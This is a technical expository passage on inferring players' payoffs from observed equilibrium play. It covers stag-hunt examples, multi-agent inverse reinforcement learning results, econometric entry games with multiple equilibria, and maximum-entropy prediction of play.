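In a game, unlike in a single agent's problem, we can also add to u(a,b) any amount c(b) that depends only on the other player's action. This changes U(a) by the same amount for every a, so it leaves everyone's incentives the same, and we can't detect it from any record of play. But it can change which outcome is good for the players. If each hunter in the stag hunt received an extra 5 whenever the other played Hare, both playing Hare would give them 6 each, while both playing Stag would still give them 3. The equilibria would be the same. An adviser who wants the hunters to do well should steer them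 towards Stag in the original game and towards Hare in the altered one, but we can't tell from their behaviour which game they are playing.

### Watching the hunters

If both hunters always play Stag, the only condition on each hunter's four payoffs is

u(S,S) ≥ u(H,S),

where the hunter's own action comes first. The payoffs against a partner who plays Hare can be anything, because the partner never does.

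In the mixed equilibrium, each hunter plays Stag with probability 1/4. Both actions must then earn the same on average, which gives one equation per hunter:

u(S,S) − u(H,S) = 3 × [u(H,H) − u(S,H)].

The left side is what the hunter gains by matching a partner who plays Stag, and the bracket is what the hunter gains by matching one who plays Hare. In the original game these gains are 3 and 1. But −3 and −1 also satisfy the equation, and a hunter with those gains wants to do the opposite of the partner.

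The equation leaves this sign open for each hunter separately. If both want to match, they are playing a stag hunt. If both want to differ, they are like two street vendors who would each rather not set up next to the other. If one wants to match and the other to differ, their interests can be directly opposed, as when a goalkeeper tries to dive to the side that the penalty taker picks. In all these games, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to play Stag with probability 1/4, so even an observer who learned their strategies exactly from unlimited data could not tell whether they were partners or opponents.

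### When the wrong payoffs make a different game

In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) use the stag hunt to show how much the feasible set can contain after an observer sees both hunters play Stag. The table below lists one hunter's payoffs in the original game and in their two examples, which we call the Stag-only game and the standoff. The other hunter's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

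| Game | u(S,S) | u(S,H) | u(H,S) | u(H,H) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both Stag; both Hare |
| Stag-only | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Both Stag |
| Standoff | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 | Both Stag; one Stag and one Hare, either way round |

In the Stag-only game, Stag is better whatever the partner does, so both playing Hare is no longer an equilibrium. The standoff has two new equilibria, in which one hunter plays Stag and the other plays Hare. The hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets −1, but the stag hunter doesn't switch because switching would lower their payoff by another 9.

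The standoff depends on a tie, since both actions give a payoff of 2 against a partner who plays Stag. If Hare's payoff there were even slightly lower, the mismatched equilibria would vanish. An observer might therefore try to avoid this problem by considering only payoffs without such ties. With one agent this works, at least in the original environment, because if the observed policy is the only optimal one under the inferred reward, an agent trained on that reward will learn that policy.

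The precaution isn't enough in a game. Suppose the true payoffs are those of the Stag-only game, and the observer infers those of the stag hunt. Under the inferred payoffs, a hunter who deviates alone from the observed equilibrium loses 3, so there is no tie. But it is also an equilibrium for both hunters to play Hare, and players trained on the inferred payoffs may settle there. They would then each get −1 in the true game, and either could gain 1 by switching to Stag.

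All optimal policies of a single agent have the same value, so an observer can judge an inferred reward by how much value the resulting policy loses. Different equilibria of one game can have different values, so Freihaut and Ramponi use a measure they call the Nash imitation gap. This is the most that any player could gain by deviating alone when everyone plays the true game with the strategies learnt under the inferred payoffs. The gap is zero exactly when those strategies are an equilibrium of the true game. It is 1 in the example just given. If the true game is the stag hunt and the observer infers the standoff, the gap can be 3, because a hare hunter whose partner plays Stag could have had 3 instead of 0.

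Players can have a low gap even if they play differently from the observed players and earn less. In the true stag hunt, two hunters who both play Hare have a gap of zero, although the observed hunters played Stag and earned three times as much.

Freihaut and Ramponi propose a stricter definition of the feasible set, which keeps only payoffs that rationalise every equilibrium of the true game. In the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium would fix the ratio of a hunter's two gains from matching at three to one, and the equilibrium in which both play Stag would rule out negative gains. This would leave only the original incentives, up to scale, and payoffs that make the hunter indifferent throughout. But players who settle on one equilibrium don't display the others. Freihaut and Ramponi also point out that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general for games that unfold over time.

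### Only averages affect behaviour

A player's payoffs affect equilibrium play only through the averages U(a), and many different payoffs have the same averages. Suppose a hunter in the mixed equilibrium tells the observer that Stag and Hare each earn 3/4 on average. Then u(S,S) and u(S,H) could still be 3 and 0, 0 and 1, or −3 and 2.

This ambiguity grows quickly with the number of players. If ten players have two actions each, every player has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 payoffs, one for each combination of actions. An equilibrium places a single condition on each player's 1,024 payoffs, which is an equation if the player uses both actions and an inequality if the player uses only one.

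The averages are enough to predict how one player would respond to some changes, such as a fee on one of that player's actions, provided the others carry on as before. They are not enough if the others change their behaviour too. If the hunter's partner starts playing Stag half the time, a hunter with the original payoffs will prefer Stag, which now earns 1.5 against 0.5 for Hare. But a hunter with payoffs of 0 and 1 for Stag and 3 and 0 for Hare, who had behaved the same way until then, will prefer Hare by the same margin. Predicting responses is harder when everyone's behaviour changes at once, but this is also the more common case, since a new tax or auction rule usually has that effect.

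The same averaging occurs in a Markov game. For the decision process that one agent faces, given the other's policy, Freihaut and Ramponi write the reward as

R̄(s,a) = Σ ν(b|s) R(s,a,b),

where ν is the other agent's policy and R(s,a,b) is the reward when the agents take actions a and b in state s. The results for a single agent apply to R̄, and the recipe with values and gaps gives every averaged reward that fits. But the observer wants R, which has a separate number for each combination of actions. If the other agent never randomises, R̄ contains only the rewards for the actions that this agent does take, and all the others are free as long as they stay within whatever bounds the observer has set.

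One way to remove the problem is to assume that rewards are separable, meaning that R(s,a,b) is the sum of a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that this can make rewards identifiable up to a constant when the agents are noisy and the observer sees them in two suitable environments. The assumption is strong, because in a one-shot game it means that a player's best action never depends on what the others do. This rules out the stag hunt, where Stag is better than Hare by 3 if the partner plays Stag and worse by 1 if the partner plays Hare. In a Markov game, agents with separable rewards can still have a reason to coordinate, because they can influence which states the others reach.

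### Mistakes that last

The loss from inferring the wrong payoffs can build up when play continues over time. Suppose two hunters choose once between Stag and Hare, receive nothing at that step, and then receive the payoff for their joint choice at every later step. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 at every later step has a discounted value of 9. If the true payoffs are those of the Stag-only game and the hunters have learnt to play Hare from an inferred stag hunt, the gap is 9 instead of 1, and with γ = 0.99 it would be 99.

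Freihaut and Ramponi use a game with the same layout to prove that the gap can be of order 1/(1 − γ) even when the observer knows the equilibrium and the transition law perfectly and chooses a feasible, non-constant reward. The gap can't be of a larger order, because discounted totals of bounded rewards grow no faster than 1/(1 − γ). This worst case requires the trained players to reach a bad equilibrium when a good one is also available, but the inferred rewards do not rule that out.

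More data would not help here, and games also require more data. Freihaut and Ramponi give an upper bound on the samples needed to estimate the feasible set when the observer can try out any joint action in any state. The bound is proportional to the number of joint actions, so if each player has two actions, every additional player doubles it.

### Estimating the set from samples

In practice, an observer sees a finite number of rounds and has to estimate the strategies from them. This is a problem for exact equilibria even in very small games, because the feasible set of payoffs changes abruptly when the probability of an action reaches zero.

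Barbara and colleagues show this with a two-action example, which we restate with the hunters. Suppose one hunter's partner always plays Stag. If the hunter always plays Stag too, equilibrium requires u(S,S) ≥ u(H,S). If the hunter plays Hare once in a million rounds, both actions must have the same average payoff, so u(S,S) = u(H,S). The two strategies are nearly impossible to tell apart, but the sets of payoffs that fit them are far apart. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the pair u(S,S) = 1 and u(H,S) = −1 fits the first strategy, and the closest pair that fits the second is 0 and 0.

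To have a 95% chance of seeing Hare at least once, an observer needs about 3,000 rounds if the hunter plays it once in a thousand rounds, and about three million if the hunter plays it once in a million. An observer who doesn't know how rare Hare might be can't rule it out after any number of rounds without seeing it. Barbara and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the feasible set from a finite number of samples of an exact equilibrium.

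They therefore add the assumption that each player takes an action either never or with at least some known probability p. A very simple method then works: count how often each player takes each action, and return all the payoffs under which those frequencies are an equilibrium. For n actions per player, an allowed error of ε in any payoff and a probability of failure δ, the number of rounds it needs grows as

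log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − p)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε²,

up to constants and logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better. The first term is the cost of finding out which actions each player uses. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 it is about 300. The second is the cost of estimating the probabilities themselves. Once the observer knows which actions are in use, the error in a player's payoffs depends only on the error in the *other* player's estimated strategy, because that strategy supplies the weights in U(a).

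It is hard to see how an observer would know p. The jump is also due more to the assumption of exact equilibrium than to how hunters behave. A person who plays Hare once in a million rounds probably did so by mistake, and it would be odd to conclude that the two actions are exactly equally good.

Barbara and colleagues also study approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than α by deviating. In the same example, let d be u(S,S) − u(H,S), and let π be the probability that the hunter plays Hare. The hunter could gain πd by always playing Stag, so d can be at most α/π. If α = 0.01 and the hunter plays Hare once in a thousand rounds, d can be at most 10. This limit excludes nothing, because payoffs between −1 and 1 never differ by more than 2. The rare slip therefore has almost no effect on the feasible set, instead of making it jump.

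The set is still sensitive to actions whose probability is close to α. If π rises from 0.5% to 1%, the limit on d falls from 2 to 1. The number of rounds needed now grows as (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α) when ε is small, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires ten times as many rounds. Somebody also has to choose the tolerance, as with the suboptimal demonstrators of Kim and colleagues.

An observer who believes that the players are in an exact equilibrium can use the same approach. Every payoff table that makes the observed play an exact equilibrium also makes it an approximate one, so the set of tables that make it an approximate equilibrium still contains the true payoffs. The observer can estimate this larger set from finite data, but it rules out fewer payoff tables.

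### Which cases a computer can solve

Because the conditions are linear, a linear programme can find feasible payoffs for any game small enough to write down. Larger games can have too many payoffs to write down. If 20 drivers each choose one of three roads, there are about 3.5 billion joint choices, and each driver has a payoff for every one.

Most games that people study have more structure than this. A driver's delay, for instance, may depend only on the road and on how many others use it, which leaves 3 × 20 = 60 unknown numbers. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) prove that if every payoff is a sum of a modest number of such unknowns, an observer who knows the structure can find in polynomial time payoffs that fit, with work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This covers several standard families, including congestion games like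 the one with the drivers and graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on the actions of that player and a few neighbours. Their method also works for correlated equilibria if the observer can write the joint distribution compactly.

Explaining a Nash equilibrium is therefore easier than finding one, which is computationally hard even with two players. Someone explaining an observed equilibrium already knows which actions the players use and with what probabilities, and has to find only the payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest that experimenters test a model by checking whether any payoffs of the assumed form fit the data. Zero payoffs always fit, so they exclude these by requiring the unknowns to add up to 1, but in graphical games constant payoffs still pass the test.

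If the structure is unknown as well, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Each clause becomes a separate game with three candidate graphs, and choosing a graph means choosing which part of the clause is true. The problem is hard because the observer must choose a structure separately for each game while keeping the payoffs the same across games. An observer who knows that one structure from a short list applies to every game can try each in turn.

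*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) measures how much the observations leave undetermined about the payoffs. It finds the two feasible games that differ most in any single payoff, and that difference is the diameter of the feasible set. Computing the diameter takes two linear programmes per cell of the payoff table if the observer knows a limit on how far the payoffs vary between observations. If the observer sees only play, the diameter is always as large as the permitted range of payoffs, because every constant game fits the observations. The measure becomes useful when the observer has other information, such as the revenue of two competing firms as well as their decisions.

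Many applications need just one set of payoffs. In 2024, Denizalp Goktas and colleagues developed efficient methods for finding payoff parameters together with an equilibrium that matches the observed behaviour. Barbara and colleagues point out that these methods need some access to the payoff functions during the search, to evaluate candidate parameters. This is reasonable for an engineer with a simulator of an electricity market, but not for someone who has only a record of what the players did. The methods also return only one member of the feasible set and do not show how much the others differ from it.

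When records are imperfect, no parameters may fit exactly. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) then chooses the parameters that minimise the total amount players could have gained by deviating alone. In the original stag hunt, this total is 4 when the hunters mismatch. The total is a convex function of the parameters whenever payoffs are linear in them, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Computing the total requires only each player's best response to what the others did, so there is no need to solve for an equilibrium.

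Feik and colleagues tested the method on a simulated market with 20 firms selling in seven places. It remained accurate with noisy observations, while an established method based on first-order conditions produced degenerate estimates. They judge success mainly by prediction, and note that a model can predict perfectly with the wrong parameters. Their guarantee that a small total implies accurate prediction also relies on a condition that gives the game a single equilibrium. The stag hunt has three equilibria, so an observer who knew the correct payoffs still could not tell what the hunters will do next.

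## Which equilibrium, and which kind, the players are in

When a game has several equilibria, the frequency of each outcome depends on both the payoffs and how the players settle on one equilibrium. To learn the payoffs, an observer must separate the two, or find conclusions that hold however the players settle. Economists have studied this problem mainly with firms deciding whether to enter a market, because records of who entered are available more often than records of what anyone earned.

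### The entry game

Suppose two firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market. Firm i earns uᵢ if it enters alone, uᵢ − 0.5 if both enter, and 0 if it stays out. The values u₁ and u₂ vary independently from market to market, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Both firms know both values, but the observer knows only their distribution. Assume for now that firms never randomise.

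A firm with u below 0 stays out whatever its rival does, and a firm with u above 0.5 always enters. A quarter of the time, a firm's u is between 0 and 0.5, and it wants to enter only if its rival stays out. If both firms are in this range, the game has two equilibria, each with a different firm as the sole entrant. This happens in 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of markets, which we call contested.

Neither firm enters in 0.25 of markets, and both enter in 0.0625. Firm 1 is the only possible sole entrant in 0.3125 of markets. If it were also the sole entrant in every market where either firm could enter alone, that share would rise to 0.375. The share of markets that firm 1 enters alone can lie anywhere between 0.3125 and 0.375, even though the observer knows the distribution of payoffs exactly.

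### What all the equilibria share

The number of entrants is the same in both equilibria of a contested market. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss used this to study car dealers in 1990, and Steven Berry used it to study airlines in 1992. In the example, suppose the observer doesn't know δ, the amount by which a rival's entry lowers a firm's profit. Both firms enter when both values of u exceed δ, which happens in a share ((1 − δ)/2)² of markets. If the observed share of markets with two entrants is 0.0625, then δ = 0.5, regardless of which firm enters the contested markets.

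This works only if the firms are fairly similar. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, point out that a market may have room for either one large firm or two small ones, so even the number of entrants can differ between equilibria.

The approach can also fail when players benefit from each other's actions, as the hunters do. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) gives an example that goes back to Boyan Jovanovic. In effect, each of two people can act at a cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and receives a benefit b, below 1, if both act. Neither acting is always an equilibrium. Both acting is also an equilibrium if both costs are below b, which happens in b² of pairs. If both people act in 9% of pairs, b may be 0.3 and every pair that can coordinate does so, or b may be nearly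 1 and only about 9% of such pairs do. Counting "both" and "neither" as one outcome doesn't help, because that outcome always occurs.

### Assuming or estimating a selection rule

An observer can get a single answer by assuming how players choose among equilibria, but the answer depends on the assumption. Suppose the harm from a rival's entry can differ between the two firms. The true harm is 0.5 for both, and a coin toss decides each contested market, so each firm enters alone in 34.375% of markets. An observer who assumes the coin toss recovers the true values. One who assumes that firm 1 gets every contested market infers a harm of 0.6 for firm 1 and 0.375 for firm 2. Both estimates fit the frequencies equally well. Under the second assumption, the inferred harm is greater for firm 1 because, if it gets every contested market and still enters alone no more often than firm 2, a rival must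 deter it more easily in other markets.

Researchers face the same choice in real applications. Berry tried one rule in which the incumbent moves first and another in which the most profitable firm moves first. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) cites his results as an example of how much the rule can affect the conclusions, and adds that researchers may have no basis in theory or data for preferring one rule over another.

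Patrick Bajari, Han Hong and Stephen Ryan proposed in 2010 to estimate the rule together with the payoffs. This is impossible in the example, which has three unknowns (two harms and firm 1's share of the contested markets) but only two frequencies from which to estimate them. Markets that differ in observable ways supply more equations. Bajari and colleagues also limit the number of unknowns by letting the selection probabilities depend on only a few quantities. De Paula notes that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for identifying the rule, and that assuming the wrong form for the rule will probably distort the estimated payoffs too.

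With an estimated rule, the observer can simulate what players will do after a change in policy, but the policy may change the rule itself. If a government publicly welcomes firm 1 to a region, both firms may come to expect firm 1 to enter the contested markets, and this expectation is enough to make it happen. The observer cannot foresee such a shift from an estimate based on earlier markets.

### Assuming nothing about selection

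Tamer showed in 2003 how to bound the probability of an outcome without assuming a rule for which equilibrium the players select. The outcome must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and at most as often as it is an equilibrium, alone or among others. For the outcome in which only firm 1 enters, these bounds are 0.3125 and 0.375, as calculated above.

The same reasoning narrows the two unknown harms to a short curve of possible pairs. Both firms enter in 6.25% of markets, so (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) = 0.25. How often each firm enters alone then limits each harm to between 0.375 and 0.6. Every pair on this curve fits the data under some selection rule, so the observer can't tell which firm competition harms more, but can tell that it harms both.

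The curve shrinks to a point if some circumstance affects only one firm and is sometimes strong enough to settle that firm's decision. The other firm then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Ciliberto and Tamer's estimates suggest that distance is one such circumstance, because long routes are unattractive to Southwest Airlines but not to the large national carriers. Cases extreme enough to settle a decision are rare, so estimates that rely on them improve slowly with more data.

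Ciliberto and Tamer applied the bounds to 2,742 American air routes in the second quarter of 2001. They modelled American, Delta, United and Southwest individually, and treated medium-sized national airlines as one player and small low-cost airlines as another. When they assumed, like Berry, that every airline does the same harm to its rivals, their estimates implied that 84% of markets had several equilibria. A market's equilibria differed in which airlines served it but never in how many did. When they let the harm depend on which airline caused it, the number of airlines also differed between equilibria in 52% of markets.

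Allowing unequal harm also changed other estimates. The estimated effect of a route's length on profits was between 4.4 and 7.0, in the model's units, under equal harm and between 0.1 and 1.0 under unequal harm. The assumption of equal harm, which had made the number of entrants predictable, had therefore probably biased the estimated payoffs. Neither model fitted very well. Both were right in only about a third of markets, even though Ciliberto and Tamer counted a prediction as correct if the observed set of airlines matched any of the predicted equilibria.

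They then simulated the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law restricting flights from Dallas Love Field mostly to Texas and nearby states. Over 93 markets, the average probability that no airline serves a market fell by 0.64, and the drop stayed between 0.62 and 0.65 across all the parameter values they could not reject. The range is narrow partly because a market that no airline wants to serve alone has only one equilibrium. For individual airlines they could give only upper limits, such as 47% of the newly served markets for Southwest and 46% for American.

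For small low-cost airlines, the maximum was 38% if the unobserved part of profits could be correlated across airlines, and 85% if it could not. This gap is far wider than the range within either version of the model, so the assumption about correlation mattered more than the selection rule that was removed. After a partial repeal in 2006, Southwest began offering connecting flights from Love Field to 43 cities outside the old limits. This agrees with the direction of the forecast but hardly tests its size.

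Bounds on one outcome at a time can leave out information when there are more than two players or actions. In 2011, Arie Beresteanu, Ilya Molchanov and Francesca Molinari found a complete set of conditions. For equilibria without randomising, the observer checks, for every group of outcomes, that play ends in that group no more often than the game has an equilibrium in it. Payoffs that pass every check fit the data under some selection rule, so the observer doesn't have to search through the rules. But six airlines with two choices each can produce 64 outcomes, which form about 18 quintillion groups, although many of the checks are redundant. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* adds that the method can test proposed payoffs but has no efficient way to find them, and that it requires computing every equilibrium of every variant of the game.

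### Data pooled from different equilibria

Observers often combine records from many groups to get enough data, and different groups may be in different equilibria. Suppose that half the pairs of hunters in a region always play Stag and the other half always play Hare, and that all of them have the original payoffs. An observer who records only how often each hunter plays Stag finds a probability of 1/2. If the observer takes this for a single mixed Nash equilibrium, both actions must earn the same against a partner who plays Stag half the time:

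½u(S,S) + ½u(S,H) = ½u(H,S) + ½u(H,H).

The observer concludes that a hunter gains as much by matching a partner on Stag as on Hare, but the true gains are 3 for Stag and 1 for Hare. More data of the same kind would make the observer more confident in this wrong answer.

The mistake is visible in the joint frequencies. Hunters who randomise independently with probability 1/2 would mismatch half the time, but these hunters never do. If they were randomising this way, the chance of seeing no mismatch even in twenty pairs, each observed once, would be about one in a million.

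An observer who recognises the two equilibria can rule out that the hunters are opponents, which the mixed equilibrium alone left open, but still can't tell the ratio of the gains. If each pair tossed a coin before each hunt, the joint frequencies would be the same, but the observer could follow one pair over several hunts to see whether it keeps to one action.

de Paula and Xun Tang turned this observation into a general result in 2012, for games in which each player has some private information. If the private information is independent across players, their actions are uncorrelated within any one equilibrium. A correlation in the pooled data therefore means that there are several equilibria. It is positive if players want to match and negative if they want to differ.

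In one of de Paula's examples, each of two players acts with probability 0.047 in the lowest equilibrium and almost 1 in the highest. If half the pairs are in each equilibrium, a player acts about 52% of the time. If players chose independently at that rate, both would act in 27% of pairs, but in fact both act in 50%. Andrew Sweeting used this kind of excess correlation to study when radio stations play commercials. If stations want to coordinate, those in one city may settle on one time and those in another city on a different time, which produces more clustering within cities than the national pattern would suggest.

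Correlation can also come from shared circumstances that the observer doesn't see. If deer are plentiful in some valleys and absent in others, hunters' choices will be correlated even if every valley has only one equilibrium. *A sharp test for equilibrium uniqueness in discrete games with private information* allows for such circumstances, but its main assumption is that the observer can measure a proxy for them, and good proxies may be hard to find.

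Many standard methods assume that groups with the same observable characteristics play the same equilibrium. This lets the observer use the measured frequencies of actions as the players' beliefs about each other, without solving for equilibria. De Paula considers the assumption reasonable for groups that share a culture or live close together, since customs often determine which equilibrium people expect. With a long record of each group's play, the observer can estimate each group separately and needs to assume only that each group's equilibrium stays the same over time.

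### Less than Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player correctly predicts the others' strategies. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, ask how much an observer can learn without assuming this. They call an action level-1 rational if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, even a mistaken one. An action is level-2 rational if it is a best response to a belief that the others are level-1 rational, and so on. Actions that are rational at every level are called rationalisable.

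The table shows how the range of possible frequencies in the entry game widens as the assumption weakens, with the distribution of u and the harm of 0.5 unchanged.

| Assumption about play | Both firms enter | Firm 1 enters alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium without randomising | 6.25% | 31.25–37.5% |
| Any Nash equilibrium | 6.25–7.8% | 31.25–37.5% |
| Correlated equilibrium | 6.25–8.1% | 31.25–37.5% |
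| Rationalisable play | 6.25–12.5% | 31.25–37.5% |
| Level-1 rational play | 6.25–25% | 12.5–37.5% |

The first four rows differ only in what can happen in contested markets. If firms randomise there, each enters with the probability that makes the other indifferent, and both enter in a quarter of contested markets on average. Private recommendations can raise that share to 29%. Under rationalisability it can reach 100%, because each firm may enter believing the other will stay out. Level-1 rationality also allows mistakes in other markets, such as a firm with u = 0.3 entering against a rival with u = 0.8 that is certain to enter.

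These differences greatly affect inference. If both firms enter in 6.25% of markets, assuming Nash equilibrium without randomising implies a harm of exactly 0.5. Assuming only rationalisable play implies a harm of at least 0.5, because the harm could be much larger if the firms sometimes enter together by mistake. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer found the same pattern in a simulation. Assuming Nash equilibrium confined the two harms to a small region around their true values, while assuming level-1 rationality gave only a lower limit on each. They note that differences in profitability between markets would narrow the region under Nash equilibrium.

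In the stag hunt, rationalisability does not rule out any outcome. Each action is a best response to a partner who takes the same action, so one hunter may choose stag and the other hare if each expects the other to make the same choice as their own.

### What the players know about each other

So far both firms have known both values of u. If each firm knows only its own, each round of reasoning narrows the predicted range of entry frequencies. A level-1 firm enters if u is above 0.5, stays out if u is below 0, and may do either in between, so it enters between 25% and 50% of the time. A level-2 firm expects this of its rival, so it enters between 37.5% and 43.75% of the time. One more round gives 39.1% to 40.6%, and the limit is 40%, the entry frequency in the only equilibrium. In a game with several equilibria, the range would stop shrinking while it still contained the lowest and highest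 equilibrium frequencies.

In this equilibrium, both firms enter in 16% of markets, each enters alone in 24%, and neither enters in 36%. When the firms had the same payoffs but knew each other's u, none of these percentages was possible. Suppose an observer wrongly assumes that the firms know each other's u, and also has to estimate the average of u, which is really 0. An average of −0.2 and a harm of zero would fit the data perfectly, so the observer would conclude that the firms don't compete.

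One remedy is to allow for anything the players might know. *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) proves that the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium under some private information are exactly the Bayes correlated equilibria. These are correlated equilibria in which the device that recommends actions can base its recommendations on everyone's payoffs, and each player considers the recommendation together with what they already know. The device is only a mathematical convenience whose recommendations stand for whatever the players may have learned about one another.

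Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, use this concept for estimation. They assume that players know their own payoffs and how the others' payoffs vary, but they assume nothing about what else players know or which equilibrium they select. The resulting set of payoffs covers both versions of the entry game, so an observer who used it would not have ruled out the true harm. They find that the set is narrow enough to be informative in simple games, even when markets differ little in observable ways. Hara, Ito and Koh (2022), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure*, extend the approach to games that unfold over time.

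How much ignorance to allow the players depends on the setting. In the version with private information, a firm with u = 0.3 enters, and loses 0.2 whenever its rival has entered too. This is plausible just after the decision, but a firm that kept losing money would eventually leave. If the records come from markets that have settled down, the observer can require that players still not want to change their actions after seeing what the others did. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) develops an equilibrium concept with this requirement. Its feasible set is never larger than the one from Bayes correlated equilibrium, and under strong assumptions about information it shrinks to the set from Nash equilibrium without randomising.

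Some assumptions about equilibrium have testable consequences. In the usual model of a procurement auction, firms with higher costs ask for higher prices. An observer can't see the costs, but can use the bids and the auction rules to work out what cost would make each bid a best response. If the implied cost falls as the bid rises, the bids can't have come from the assumed equilibrium. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information*, applied such a test to auctions for asphalt paving. They found evidence against the equilibrium in data where earlier work had detected collusion, and none where it had not. A rejection doesn't show which assumption failed, since collusion, systematic differences between bidders or related costs could each lead to one.

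### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists have proposed general rules for which equilibrium players will choose. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave the two best-known rules their standard form in 1988. One of these rules is based on payoff dominance. An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. In the stag hunt, both playing Stag payoff-dominates both playing Hare because it gives each hunter 3 instead of 1.

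Risk dominance compares what players would lose by deviating alone. With two players and two actions, it selects the equilibrium where the product of the players' losses is larger. The product is 3 × 3 = 9 for Stag and 1 × 1 = 1 for Hare, so both rules select Stag. The rules disagree if a hare hunter always gets 2, whatever the partner does. Stag still gives both players more when both choose it, but the products are now 1 × 1 = 1 for Stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for Hare, so risk dominance selects Hare. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either action would also choose Hare, which gives 2, compared with an average of 1.5 for Stag.

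Payoff dominance doesn't select an equilibrium in a contested market, because each firm prefers the one in which it is the entrant. Risk dominance compares u₁(0.5 − u₂) with u₂(0.5 − u₁). The first is larger exactly when u₁ is larger than u₂, so risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which the more profitable firm enters. Berry's rule, in which that firm moves first, gives the same result.

An observer who adopts one of these rules can draw conclusions from the equilibria that players did not choose. Suppose both hunters play Stag, and the observer knows that both playing Hare is also an equilibrium. If the hunters have identical payoffs, risk dominance implies that a hunter gains at least as much from matching a partner who plays Stag as from matching one who plays Hare. Payoff dominance implies that both hunters are at least as well off hunting stag together as hunting hare together.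 The observer could not learn this from the hunters' incentives alone, because a bonus that depends only on the partner's action can change which equilibrium is better for them without changing any decision. An adviser who uses payoff dominance to find out which equilibrium is better for the hunters is therefore assuming the answer, because the rule presupposes that they play the better one.

Payoff dominance has some support in particular settings. De Paula mentions research on households suggesting that couples avoid outcomes that are worse for both of them. But neither rule can explain a region in which half the pairs play Stag and half play Hare with the same payoffs, unless the rule ranks the two equilibria equally. An observer who insisted on either rule would have to infer that the pairs have different payoffs, when they may differ only in their histories.

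## Maximum entropy as a rule for predicting play in games

An observer who only wants to predict play can try to do so without first identifying the players' equilibrium. Waugh and colleagues extend the maximum entropy rule from one agent to several players with unknown payoffs. Instead of requiring the prediction to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, as the single-agent rule does, they require it to leave the players with no more regret than their observed play did, whatever their payoffs are.

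### Regret without known payoffs

The method assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of features that the observer can measure, with unknown weights. For drivers choosing routes, the features might be travel time and fuel. In the stag hunt, let the stag feature be 1 if both hunters play Stag and the hare feature be 1 if both play Hare. The true weights are then 3 for stag and 1 for hare.

A deviation is a rule such as "play Hare whenever the recommendation is Stag". Its regret features are the changes it would make to the player's features. A hunter who switches from Stag to Hare loses the stag if the partner plays Stag, a change of (−1, 0), and gains a hare if the partner plays Hare, a change of (0, 1). These changes give regrets of −3 and 1 under the true weights. The observer can average the regret features over the observed play without knowing the weights. Let r_f(σ) be this average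 for deviation f when the joint distribution of play is σ.

Waugh and colleagues require the predicted distribution σ̂ to satisfy

max_f w·r_f(σ̂) ≤ max_f w·r_f(σ) for every weighting w.

The true weights are among these weightings, so if no deviation from the observed play would gain a player more than some small amount, no deviation from the predicted play would either. If a prediction fails the condition for even one weighting, the players may have those weights and would then regret the predicted play more than their actual play.

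These infinitely many conditions are equivalent to a finite set, which requires each predicted vector r_f(σ̂) to be a weighted average of the observed vectors. If a predicted vector were not such an average, a plane would separate it from all the observed vectors, and the direction perpendicular to that plane would give a weighting under which its regret exceeded every observed regret. The finite conditions are linear, so the distributions that satisfy them form a region with flat sides, which Waugh and colleagues call the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope.

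Suppose again that half the pairs of hunters in a region always play Stag and the other half always play Hare. The observed vectors are (−½, 0) for switching from Stag to Hare, (0, −½) for switching from Hare to Stag, and (0, 0) for the trivial deviation of obeying every recommendation. No average of these vectors has a positive entry, but any mismatch would produce one, since a lone stag hunter could have gained a hare by switching. The prediction must therefore give mismatches no probability and neither remaining outcome more than half, so it must equal the observed distribution.

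### Choosing from the polytope

Most polytopes contain many distributions, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy. Lagrange's method gives it the form

σ̂(a) = exp(−Σ_f θ_f·r_f(a)) / Z(θ),

where r_f(a) holds the regret features of deviation f at outcome a, θ_f is a vector of weights for that deviation, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outcomes that the players would regret are less likely. To find the weights, the observer solves the dual problem, which is to minimise the convex function

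Σ_f max_g θ_f·r_g(σ) + log Z(θ),

where g runs over the deviations. The gradient for θ_f is r_g(σ) − r_f(σ̂), where g is now the deviation with the largest observed regret under θ_f. This is again observed minus predicted. If the predicted regret for f is too large, a step against the gradient makes the outcomes responsible for it rarer.

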